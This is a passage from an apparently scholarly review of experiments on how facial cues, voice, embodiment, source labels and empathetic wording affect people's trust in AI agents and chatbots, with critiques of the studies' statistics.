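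In *TANDE*, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026) tested nods and sounds separately. Thirty-six young adults each talked about stressful situations with three versions of an animated character. One stayed still while it listened, one nodded and gestured, and one nodded, gestured and said "mhm". The same language model supplied the conversation in all three. Average ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement were almost the same across the versions, but twenty-five participants described the nodding positively, while fifteen disliked the "mhm" or had mixed feelings about it. One said "it felt like I was constantly getting cut off". Twelve preferred the still version.

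The character's timing explains some of these complaints. It gave about eight signals a minute, a rate taken from recordings of young adults in conversation, with some random variation but no regard to what the user was saying. A badly timed "mhm" interrupts the user, whereas a nod is silent and easy to ignore. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by badly timed sounds, and well-timed ones might do better.

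Delay is also a problem. As Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voice Agents*, a conventional system turns speech into text, works out a reply and turns the reply into speech. Each stage adds delay, and the transcript loses tone of voice and any overlap between speakers. Our user's "so that's great" would reach the language model without the flat tone in which it was said. Newer models process sound more directly and can listen while they speak. One of them, Moshi, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds.

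Yet a fast reply can seem thoughtless. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), an agent that adjusted its pauses to the context scored 5.74 for listening quality in conversations about careers, against 5.05 for an agent with fixed pacing. Participants took the pauses as a sign of serious thought. The pauses raised closeness-based trust but had no detectable effect on performance-based trust, which is reasonable, since a longer pause doesn't make advice more accurate.

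### The same words with three different faces

Most comparisons of embodied agents change the agent's words as well as its face. Park, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction*, kept the language constant. Seventy university students and staff each spent 15 minutes discussing romantic worries with one of three versions of a virtual human.

| Version | What the system took in | What the virtual human's face did |
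|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The user's speech | Stayed neutral |
| Word-based | The user's speech | Matched the emotional tone of its own replies |
| Face-based | The user's speech and face | Combined the tone of the conversation with the user's expression |

The system described emotions with two numbers from −1 to 1: valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how stirred up the person is. In the word-based version, a language model scored each reply, and the system turned the scores into a facial expression. Condolences, for example, might get a valence of −0.8. In the face-based version, a second network also estimated the two numbers from live video of the user, and the animated face reflected both sets of scores.

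Participants rated the face-based version higher on affective empathy than the neutral one (p < .001). The word-based version fell in between and did not differ significantly from either at the 5% level. Facial movements also seemed more natural in the face-based version than in the neutral one. Ratings of cognitive empathy did not differ reliably, perhaps because people judge understanding mainly by words, which were the same in every version.

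The questionnaire included the statement "I trusted what the virtual human said". Park and colleagues present the measures that showed significant or nearly significant differences, but they do not report an effect on this one. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a responsive face raises trust.

Some of the improvement in empathy ratings may come from removing a mismatch between words and expression, because the neutral version gave supportive replies with a blank face. Park and colleagues also label this outcome "perceived emotional similarity", and the closest item on the questionnaire is "I felt that the virtual human experienced emotions similar to mine". Mirroring users' faces seems to have made them more likely to believe that the virtual human felt something, with no detectable increase in how well understood they felt.

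### A human face beside empathetic replies

An agent's appearance can influence trust even when its face never moves. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed 80 Chinese students 18 still pictures of medical chatbots. The chatbot appeared as a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. Its replies either included empathetic phrases, such as "your concern is understandable", or gave the same medical information without them. The students rated their trust in each chatbot, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

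Users trusted the chatbot most when it had a photograph and least when it had an icon. Empathetic replies increased trust in all three versions, and the increase was larger the more human the chatbot looked. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a human face leads people to expect human manners, and that empathetic replies meet this expectation.

They report the size of these effects as partial eta squared:

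η<sub>p</sub><sup>2</sup> = SS<sub>effect</sub> / (SS<sub>effect</sub> + SS<sub>error</sub>)

SS<sub>effect</sub> is the variation in ratings that the experimental change accounts for, and SS<sub>error</sub> is the variation left unexplained in the same comparison. The values were 0.902 for appearance, 0.741 for empathy and 0.064 for the interaction between them. The first two are very large for psychology, but 0.902 does not mean that appearance explains 90% of people's trust in a medical chatbot.

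Every participant rated every version, so lasting differences between trusting and suspicious people don't add to the error term. Averaging over three pictures per condition reduces the error term further. The reported statistics imply that the average rise in trust from empathetic replies was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the individual rises. An average rise of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale would give the same effect size of 0.741 if the individual rises had a standard deviation of 0.18. The effect size therefore shows that people responded similarly, but not whether their trust rose by a lot.

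The set-up encouraged participants to respond alike. They saw the versions one after another with little else changing, so they could easily notice what the researchers had varied and guess what they expected. In a pilot study, 30 other people rated the two kinds of reply 5.09 and 2.61 for empathy, and they agreed remarkably closely, with standard deviations below 0.3. Nobody in the main study had a conversation, needed medical help or received a wrong answer. The ranking of the first impressions is believable, but the effects would probably be smaller for a patient who meets only one chatbot.

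The photograph earned the most trust, but it also drew attention away from the advice. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about 13% less time looking at the conversation when it appeared beside the photograph than when it appeared beside the icon, after adjustment for the size of each area on the screen. Participants looked at the text for longer when the replies were empathetic, but those replies were also longer.

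### Robots that look almost human

Robots and animations often look almost human, but not fully human as a photograph of a person does. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human and people start to feel uneasy. This dip in liking is called the "uncanny valley".

*Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2016) compared Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man, with Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but is plainly a machine. Fifty-eight Japanese students each had mock job interviews with one of the two robots. A hidden operator made the robot respond either approvingly, with nods and an encouraging "un", or dismissively, with head-shakes and a rude "asso".

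| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Robovie, approving | Robovie, dismissive | Robovie overall | Geminoid overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.64 | 4.07 | 4.86 | 4.22 |
| Perceived empathy | 4.93 | 3.12 | 4.02 | 3.43 |

The android's behaviour made no detectable difference to its ratings. Overall, students trusted the android about as little as they trusted the machine-like robot when it behaved rudely.

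The uncanny valley is only one possible explanation. Both robots spoke with the same synthetic voice, which may have suited the machine-like robot but not the android. Złotowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted agents more when the voice and face were both human or both artificial. The android's stern face may also have affected the results. And the study compared only two robots, too few to show an uncanny valley. According to Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, showing one requires at least three levels of human-likeness, preferably five, and separate ratings of how human and how eerie each agent seems.

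Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect, and the results seemed to depend partly on whether an agent's look, sound and behaviour fitted together. Most of the studies used still images or imagined situations and asked people how much they trusted the agent, which may not predict what people do. In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, described in the review, people said they trusted agents more when the agents looked more human, but whether they followed the advice depended on how good it was. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reports two recent robot experiments that led to the conclusion in its title.

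Sound can affect trust even without speech. *Music and trust formation* describes an experiment in which 40 American students watched a robot gesture to human sounds such as "woohoo", the same sounds with a metallic effect, short musical phrases, or silence. Human sounds made the robot seem more trustworthy than music did, but only marginally more than the metallic versions did. The robot seemed least trustworthy with music, which ranked below silence. The sounds were bursts of emotion, so the results don't show which speaking voice suits which robot.

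A more expressive face may also increase trust. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* reports that 30 French health professionals trusted a robot more when its facial expressions were more pronounced. However, a face can be expressive without responding to anyone's feelings. Złotowski and colleagues mention earlier research in which trust rose when a robot's empathy fitted the user's situation.

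### A robot, a screen or just words

To find out what a body adds, researchers need to give the same empathetic behaviour to agents with and without one. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) connected one language model to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and to a voice chatbot on a laptop. They instructed the model to be either empathetic or neutral. Sixty people each talked with one of the four resulting agents about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble.

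Neither trust nor perceived empathy differed reliably among the four agents. Average empathy scores were 25.3 for the empathetic robot and 25.7 for the neutral one, and 24.1 and 24.8 for the two chatbots. Because participants did not find the empathetic versions more empathetic, the experiment could not show how perceived empathy affects trust. The empathy also concerned Katie's troubles rather than the participant's own. The paper reports 26 error degrees of freedom, but 60 people in four groups should give 56, so either the analysis left out many participants or the figure is a mistake.

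Other comparisons also give little sign that a physical body increases trust. *AI Apology* (2024) describes a study by Pei and colleagues in which people trusted both a physical and a virtual robot more than a map interface, with no reported difference between the two robots. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* reports an experiment in which 17 doctors and nurses gave similar trust ratings to advice from a robot and from a computer, although they had a better attitude towards the robot. A visible character may therefore have an advantage over a bare interface, whether or not it has a physical body, but neither study tested empathy.

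### Showing a chatbot's "inner reflections"

In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) tried to give a text chatbot something like a listener's facial expression. They added a separate line of text below the conversation. After each message from the user, a short reflection appeared there letter by letter, and the chatbot's reply followed about a second later. For our user, the line might read "Feeling the weight of their waiting".

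The reflections were text the model was prompted to write, not a view into its workings. It had to write these "inner thoughts", of at most six words, before a reply of two or three sentences. The thoughts had to be in the first person, such as "That makes me sad", and could not address the user. The model broke that last rule in 11.4% of cases, for example with "Feeling your frustration and helplessness".

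In the experiment, 188 people chatted for roughly ten minutes about a difficult situation involving another person. The model wrote reflections for everyone, but only half the participants saw them. This was a good control because writing a reflection first could have changed the model's next reply.

| Median score out of 100 | Reflections hidden | Reflections shown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
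| Perceived empathy overall | 64.5 | 74.0 | 14.7% |
| Emotional responsiveness | 66.1 | 75.1 | 13.6% |
| Understanding and trust | 67.1 | 73.8 | 10.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant but small (r = 0.15 to 0.18). The difference in understanding and trust was barely significant (p = .046), with no correction for testing several outcomes. Because that score combines understanding with trust, people may have felt better understood without trusting the chatbot more. Participants who saw the reflections did not write more or stay longer to a significant degree.

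The extra second before the reply may have contributed to the effect, since people in *Hear You in Silence* took pauses as a sign of thought. Users may also have believed they were seeing the chatbot's private feelings, but Schmidmaier and colleagues did not ask how people understood the display. They recommend avoiding claims of real emotion, but their own prompt encouraged them, so a version that followed the recommendation might produce a smaller gain.

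## Do people find machine empathy convincing, and does knowing its source matter?

People usually find a language model's replies more empathetic than a person's when they don't know who wrote them, but they think less of a reply once they learn that a machine wrote it. Researchers measure each effect by controlling the source label, which tells readers whether a message came from a person or an AI.

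### Ratings without labels

The best-known comparison is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 195 questions from the public that physicians had answered on the Reddit forum AskDocs. Health professionals rated both replies to each question without knowing who had written them. The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 comparisons, and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

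Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed this study and 14 others from 2024 in which language models and health workers answered real patients. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. In the other two, dermatologists did better. The studies used different scales, so the reviewers converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

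d = (M<sub>AI</sub> − M<sub>human</sub>) / SD

The Ms are average ratings, and SD is the typical spread of ratings around the average. Pooling the thirteen studies with suitable figures, including one of the two that favoured dermatologists, gave d = 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.87 this is 73%, so the human reply would score higher about 27% of the time.

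Individual results ranged from −0.99 in a study of dermatologists to 2.08 in a study of replies to patients' complaints. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a similar average, 1.02. But the two reviews share some studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, so the second adds little independent support.

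These reviews mostly concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) describes a test of two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on health questions from Reddit. Assessors rated both models' replies as more empathetic than those from physicians. The assessors rated GPT-5's replies as not empathetic more often than Gemini's, which fits the finding by Lv and colleagues that GPT-5's lists of options could sound cold.

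Physicians answering questions online may not be trying very hard to be empathetic, so Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4 with people who were trying to be. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, asked ten members of the public for compassionate replies, and kept those of the five best writers. Fifty-four raters, who did not know the source, gave the human replies an average of 3.50 out of 5 for compassion and GPT-4's replies 4.08 (d = 0.73). GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences (0.85 points) than for good ones (0.32 points).

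A later experiment in the same series used replies from five volunteers at a crisis line in Toronto. The 126 raters, who weren't told who wrote each reply, scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 of a point higher for compassion and preferred them 74% of the time. However, the volunteers had trained to support people by telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voices, and that expertise may not carry over to writing. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters judged the volunteers' written replies about as compassionate as those of the five selected members of the public.

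### What the raters were judging

Nearly all of these comparisons rest on written text, which can't show a doctor leaning forward, pausing or looking worried. The human writers in many of the studies also had little reason to write at length. Physicians on Reddit, for example, answer strangers for free and don't expect to see them again. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. GPT-4 had a smaller lead than average in one of these (d = 0.48), and dermatologists did better in the other. These two studies are the closest of the 15 to ordinary care, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

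All the raters in the review were onlookers, who can judge how kind a reply sounds without knowing whether it would help the person who asked. A few researchers have studied people in live conversation. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes an experiment in which 322 students chatted by text, either taking turns to ask increasingly personal questions or making small talk. All of them believed they were talking to another person, but half were talking to a character generated by a Google model. According to the headline, such conversations can feel deeper than those with real people. AI's advantage in blind comparisons may therefore extend beyond single messages.

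Length also complicates the comparison, because chatbots tend to write more than people do. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies received higher ratings for compassion. In one study in the Howcroft review, ChatGPT gave both full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Its answers as a whole scored higher than those from surgeons and their staff, but the brief ones did not score significantly higher. A long reply from a person is reasonable evidence of care because it takes time to write, whereas a chatbot can produce one in seconds.

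The measures were weak too. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated methods, most often a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" The other study compared ChatGPT with neurologists using the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about whether a practitioner listens and understands. Its effect size (d = 0.15) was the smallest of the pooled results that favoured AI. The questionnaire may not be the reason, because the study was unusual in other ways, such as using only four patient questions. But when raters answer a single question about "empathy or bedside manner", they can give a high score for anything they like about a reply, including its thoroughness.

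### What an AI label takes away

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person and others to an AI. When participants thought a person had written the replies, they found them more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and models.

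The loss came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling (affective empathy) and care (sympathy), and was smaller for replies that showed understanding (cognitive empathy). A user who knows that a chatbot is replying may still find that "It sounds as if the waiting is the hardest part" describes their week well, while "I feel the dread with you" is likely to seem fake. Kind replies also become less convincing, because caring about someone involves more than choosing caring words.

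Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a reply presented as human-written as less empathetic and supportive when they believed an AI had helped with it, even though nobody had told them so. If such suspicion becomes common, people who write every word themselves could also get less credit for their empathy.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a reply and who the label said had written it. Participants recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives and rated how strongly they felt six emotions. Either another participant or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, then wrote a reply. The researchers had the chatbot match the typical length of the human replies, which removes one of the main objections to the blind comparisons. The original participants returned to read the reply, which was correctly labeled for some and mislabeled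 for others.

cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics, reruns the analysis on the data from 455 participants. It gives these differences on seven-point scales, to which the last column adds their sum:

| Rating | AI wrote it, not a person | Label says AI, not a person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
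| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Adding the effect of the AI's wording to the effect of the AI label estimates how a reply written by AI and labeled as AI compares with one written by a human and labeled as human. This is reasonable because the AI label had about the same negative effect whoever had written the reply. For feeling heard, the gain from the AI's wording and the loss from the label nearly cancel. Wakslak also says this in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the USC Marshall business school's account of the study.

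The other two rows show that people who knew a machine had written to them still credited it with capturing what they had said, but felt less connected to it. The machine label lowered the connection score the most. That score averages ratings of closeness, connection and trust, so it is the closest the experiment comes to measuring closeness-based trust.

The chatbot identified participants' emotions more accurately than the human writers did. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that it concentrated on emotional support, while people tended to give too many practical suggestions. The human writers were untrained, so this shows that a chatbot can avoid a common mistake, but not how it would compare with a good counsellor. Participants with a more positive attitude to AI penalised responses less for being labelled as AI.

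Labels can affect judgements of reliability as well as empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) told people that medical advice came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Each group had about 350 people, and all three found the advice equally easy to understand. Those who thought AI had been involved rated it as less empathetic (d = 0.26–0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28–0.29). They rated it no higher when they thought a human had worked with the AI than when they thought the AI had worked alone. This matters for hospitals that plan to have doctors check messages drafted by AI.

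### A worked case: trust under four conditions

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured how a reply's wording and its author label each affect trust. They reused 65 AskDocs questions and their replies from a set collected by Ayers and colleagues. Each of 1,454 people in the United States read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including "How much do you trust this response?" Some replies came from a physician and others from a chatbot. The researchers told participants that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, regardless of who actually had.

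| Average trust | Label says chatbot | Label says physician | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.58 | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.76 | 3.12 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the wording | 0.82 | 0.82 | |

Comparing the rows shows that the chatbot's wording earned 0.82 of a point more trust than the physicians', under either label. Comparing the columns shows that a physician's name on the reply added 0.36 of a point, whoever had written it. Neither effect changed the size of the other, so the two add up. People placed the most trust in chatbot replies they believed a physician had written, and the least in physicians' replies they believed a chatbot had written.

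Outside an experiment, users should see only correctly labeled replies. With correct labels, the chatbot's replies scored 3.58 and the physicians' scored 3.12. The chatbot's wording raised its score by 0.82 relative to the physicians', and its label lowered it by 0.36, leaving a difference of 0.46. People therefore trusted the chatbot's replies less when they knew the source, but still more than the physicians'.

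Ruben and colleagues also report partial eta squared values of 0.55 for the wording and 0.25 for the label. Their error term has 59 degrees of freedom, which suggests that they averaged the ratings for each medical question. Averaging inflates these values, as in the study of chatbot faces by Ouyang and colleagues, so the differences in points are easier to interpret.

Ratings of empathy, information quality, liking and overall goodness followed the same general pattern, but a chatbot label lowered ratings of the information by about 0.2 of a point on average, roughly half the drop in trust. People may have been reluctant to depend on a chatbot even when they thought its information was good. They may have doubted its benevolence or integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, more than its ability, though Ruben and colleagues did not ask about these separately.

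Excluding participants may have biased the comparison of labels. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who paid attention, summarised the question accurately, and remembered who had supposedly written the reply. In the final sample, 978 people had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the exclusions caused this imbalance, the groups may no longer be comparable. For example, people who doubted that a chatbot could have written the reply may have been more likely to fail the memory check. The comparison of wording is more reliable because about equal numbers of people read each kind of reply under a given label.

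To find out what was different about the replies, eleven trained students divided them up, so that five or six students rated each reply for 13 features, from 1 (absent) to 3 (very present). The students did not know that a chatbot had written any of the replies. These are eight of the features:

| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
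| Personal attention, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 |

The chatbot used more emotional language, but the largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed. The chatbot's replies were also better organised and contained more medical information. People might reasonably trust a thorough answer more than a rushed one, whatever its tone. The extra 0.82 of a point therefore reflects the whole style of reply, and only experiments that vary empathy alone can show how much of it is due to empathy.

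One exchange in the study shows how loosely these features relate to meeting someone's needs. A 28-year-old feared having an undiagnosed narrowing of the aorta and had read that untreated people live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never receive treatment, and added "you will not drop dead suddenly". The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and recommended seeing a cardiologist, but never addressed the figure that had caused the panic. The chatbot's reply was calmer and tidier, but the physician's dealt more directly with the fear.

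No one in this experiment checked whether the replies were medically correct. Participants reported how much they trusted a response to an imagined problem, so the results do not show whether the chatbot deserved that trust or whether patients would have acted on its advice.

### Choosing a person and preferring the machine

In most experiments, researchers assign people to a human or an AI source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose. In their first study, 152 people read 20 short scenes, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died, and imagined themselves there. After each scene, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

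Participants chose a human reply over an AI reply 57% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies 0.89 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Two studies with students found the same pattern. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or AI should reply to each. Some hours later, those who had chosen both at least once received two replies, one to a situation for which they had chosen a person and one to a situation for which they had chosen AI.

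| Study | Chose a person | AI's lead on feeling heard, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2: student assistants wrote the human replies | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3: carefully selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4: participants' own situations | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but the preference for people was moderate. Participants chose AI about four times in ten, and in the fourth study a quarter of them chose it most of the time. The choice may depend on the situation. *Do people want empathy from AI?* gives the hypothetical example of an academic whose paper has been rejected, who is embarrassed to tell colleagues and thinks friends outside the field wouldn't understand. A chatbot might appeal to that person for reasons unrelated to the quality of its replies.

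The ratings also come from a selected set of cases, because people rated the AI only when they had chosen it. Those who never chose it never rated it, and the rest may have turned to it for the kinds of problem they expected it to handle well. So although the results show that people who choose AI tend to be pleased with what they get, people who avoid it might not be equally pleased.

Choosing a source also differs from rating a reply, because people choose before they have anything to read and must rely on what they think about humans and machines. General distrust of algorithms could explain much of the preference for humans, and Wenger and colleagues accept that this preference may have little to do with empathy in particular. It can still be strong. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* that participants in the research by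 Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait considerably longer for a human reply when they could have had one from an AI at once.

One proposed explanation is that human empathy takes effort. The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that this is partly why it is valuable, because making the effort shows the other person that they matter. The results partly supported this. People felt more heard when they thought a writer had made more effort, and in the second study the link was stronger for human writers. A one-point rise in perceived effort went with a rise of 1.09 points in feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI ones.

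But participants in all four studies thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. If they chose humans to get more effortful replies, they were choosing the source they rated lower on effort. They may have judged effort by length and polish, or answered as if the AI were a person. Effort could still affect the choice, since people may expect it from a human before they have seen the reply. However, the effort ratings contradict it as an explanation for how people rate the replies they receive.

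There is better support for the idea that the AI label matters because people believe machines cannot share feelings. Rubin and colleagues found that the label had the largest negative effect on replies that emphasised sharing and care, which is consistent with this idea. Festor and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, in which 500 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. The AI label lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to understand them.

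There is less evidence on authenticity. Wenger and colleagues asked people whether each reply felt authentic and whether they felt connected to its author. AI replies did not consistently score higher than those of good human writers on these questions, although they scored higher on empathy and feeling heard. This fits Yin and colleagues' data, in which the label had a large effect on connection. But perceived authenticity may not be a separate cause. A reply could seem inauthentic because it claims a feeling the reader doesn't believe its author has, and none of these experiments changed one belief while holding the other constant.

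### Does a labelled AI reply still beat a human one?

The study by Rubin and colleagues cannot show how AI replies compare with human replies when both are honestly labeled, because an AI wrote all the replies. Other experiments allow that comparison.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | AI score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Physicians on Reddit | People imagining they were the patient | Trust: +0.46 out of 5 |
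| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third study | Crisis-line volunteers | Onlookers | Compassion: +0.38 out of 5 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Members of the public | Onlookers | Understanding: +0.40 out of 5; shared feeling: −0.23 |
| Yin and colleagues | Other participants | People whose situation it was | Feeling heard: −0.11 out of 7 |
| Wenger and colleagues, fourth study | Members of the public | People whose situation it was, after choosing the source | Feeling heard: +0.26 out of 7 |

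Studies disagree partly because they ask about different things. Replies correctly labelled as AI-written score well on understanding and compassionate wording but poorly on shared feeling and connection, so whether AI rates above, level with or below humans can depend on the questionnaire. Festor and colleagues found AI ahead on one measure and behind on another with the same texts and readers, although the difference in shared feeling could have been due to chance.

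The raters' own involvement may matter too. Onlookers judge how well a reply is written, but people with a real problem may care more about whether anyone has listened. Yin and colleagues studied people with real problems and found no advantage for AI replies that were correctly labelled as AI. Wenger and colleagues also studied people with real problems and found a small advantage, but their participants had asked for the AI reply. People who like AI penalise it less, so letting participants choose should reduce the effect of the label. Wenger and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a newer model than the one behind Bing Chat at the time.

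The AI's lead depends heavily on the quality of the human replies. When Wenger and colleagues replaced their assistants' replies with selected ones, the AI's lead in making people feel heard fell by three-quarters. Ruben and colleagues compared AI with physicians writing hurriedly on Reddit, who are easier to outperform, and this may explain why the AI kept a clear lead even when replies were labelled. But Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that AI also outperformed crisis-line volunteers, so weak human replies cannot fully explain its lead.

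Researchers also disagree about how much the AI label lowers ratings. Contrary to Rubin and colleagues, Festor and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of a bias against AI. Their first experiment found no significant effect of the label on any of four ratings. But almost a third of the original participants could not recall their instructions, so the label was evidently easy to miss. In the second experiment, every page repeated the label beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and shared feeling by about 0.3 of a point each. Ruben and colleagues found a similar drop in trust, of 0.36 of a point.

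Festor and colleagues also counted a result as significant only if p was below .01, rather than the usual .05. At the usual threshold, all four ratings in their second experiment would be significantly lower with the label. Some participants may also have doubted the AI label, because Festor and colleagues had chosen the texts that earlier readers thought most likely to be human. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable with AI since the earlier studies, but testing that would require repeating an experiment with the same texts several years apart.

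## Does expressed empathy raise trust, and which kind does?

The comparisons between chatbots and physicians could not separate the effect of empathy from that of a longer, tidier reply. Separating them requires changing only how an agent responds to feelings. A few experiments come close to this, but their results conflict on whether trust rises.

*Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005), an early study, found that people rated an embodied agent as more likeable and trustworthy when it expressed emotions about them. They also felt more cared for and supported. The agent's emotions about itself had no such effect. Each of the 96 participants used an agent that expressed emotions about itself, about the participant, about both or about neither. For example, an agent might be pleased with its own good luck or sorry about the participant's bad luck.

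Both kinds of emotion suggest that the agent has an inner life, so the comparison counts against the idea that seeming to have one is enough to gain trust. But the agent used both its face and its words, and it mixed empathy with sympathy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these. Of the eight earlier experiments that Seitz lists, this is the only one with trust among its main results. The others found gains in outcomes such as mood, perceived support, satisfaction and willingness to keep using the agent.

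### What the pooled results cover

Two large reviews from 2025 combine many experiments on chatbots. Both report Hedges' g, which is the standardised mean difference d with a correction for small samples:

g = J × d, where J = 1 − 3 / (4*df* − 1)

Here *d* compares a modified chatbot with a plain one, and *df* is the number of participants minus two. *J* is about 0.96 with ten people in each group and approaches 1 as samples grow.

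*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) combines 800 results from 142 papers with 41,642 participants. Social cues are features that make a chatbot seem more human, such as a name or a profile picture. Adding them improved users' responses by g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). If responses follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a user of the more human-like chatbot would respond more favourably than a user of the plainer one about 60% of the time.

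That figure is an average over many outcomes, including trust, attitudes, feelings, rapport and behaviour, and the size of the effect varied among them. It is also an average over many cues, so it includes chatbots with a friendly name and no empathy as well as empathetic ones.

The other review, *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It covers only agents that discuss health, have no visible body and let users type or speak freely. It pools 25 experiments with 4,525 participants.

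| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' evaluations of the agent | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use, such as intending to use the agent or confiding in it | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes, such as intending to follow advice | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Empathetic replies were the most common of the eleven techniques these experimenters used, appearing in 18 of the 31 studies in the wider review. The others included jokes, small talk, and explanations of a diagnosis, and a user might well trust an agent more for explaining its diagnosis than for sympathising. Some chatbots used several techniques at once. One combined empathetic phrases with humorous GIFs and cheerful emojis. The "evaluations" include trust, but also likeability, satisfaction, and perceived warmth, which empathetic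 language should raise almost by definition.

The first and third rows show that better communication made people think more highly of a health agent but had no detectable effect on their use of it. Part of this gap may arise because different experiments measured different outcomes. Qin and colleagues judged only one of the 25 experiments to have a low risk of bias, and eleven to have a high risk. Their search ended in 2023, so most of the chatbots predate current language models. The effect on use was smaller in more recent experiments, by 0.04 for each later year, perhaps because conversational machines were no longer novel.

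### Warmer but less authentic

Seitz designed three experiments to separate the kinds of empathy. In the first, 355 people imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and worsened when they breathed. They then described it to one of four medical chatbots, mostly by pressing buttons. All four asked the same questions and gave the same assessment, that such symptoms come from muscular tension in seven cases out of ten, an upper spine problem in two, and a heart attack in fewer than one.

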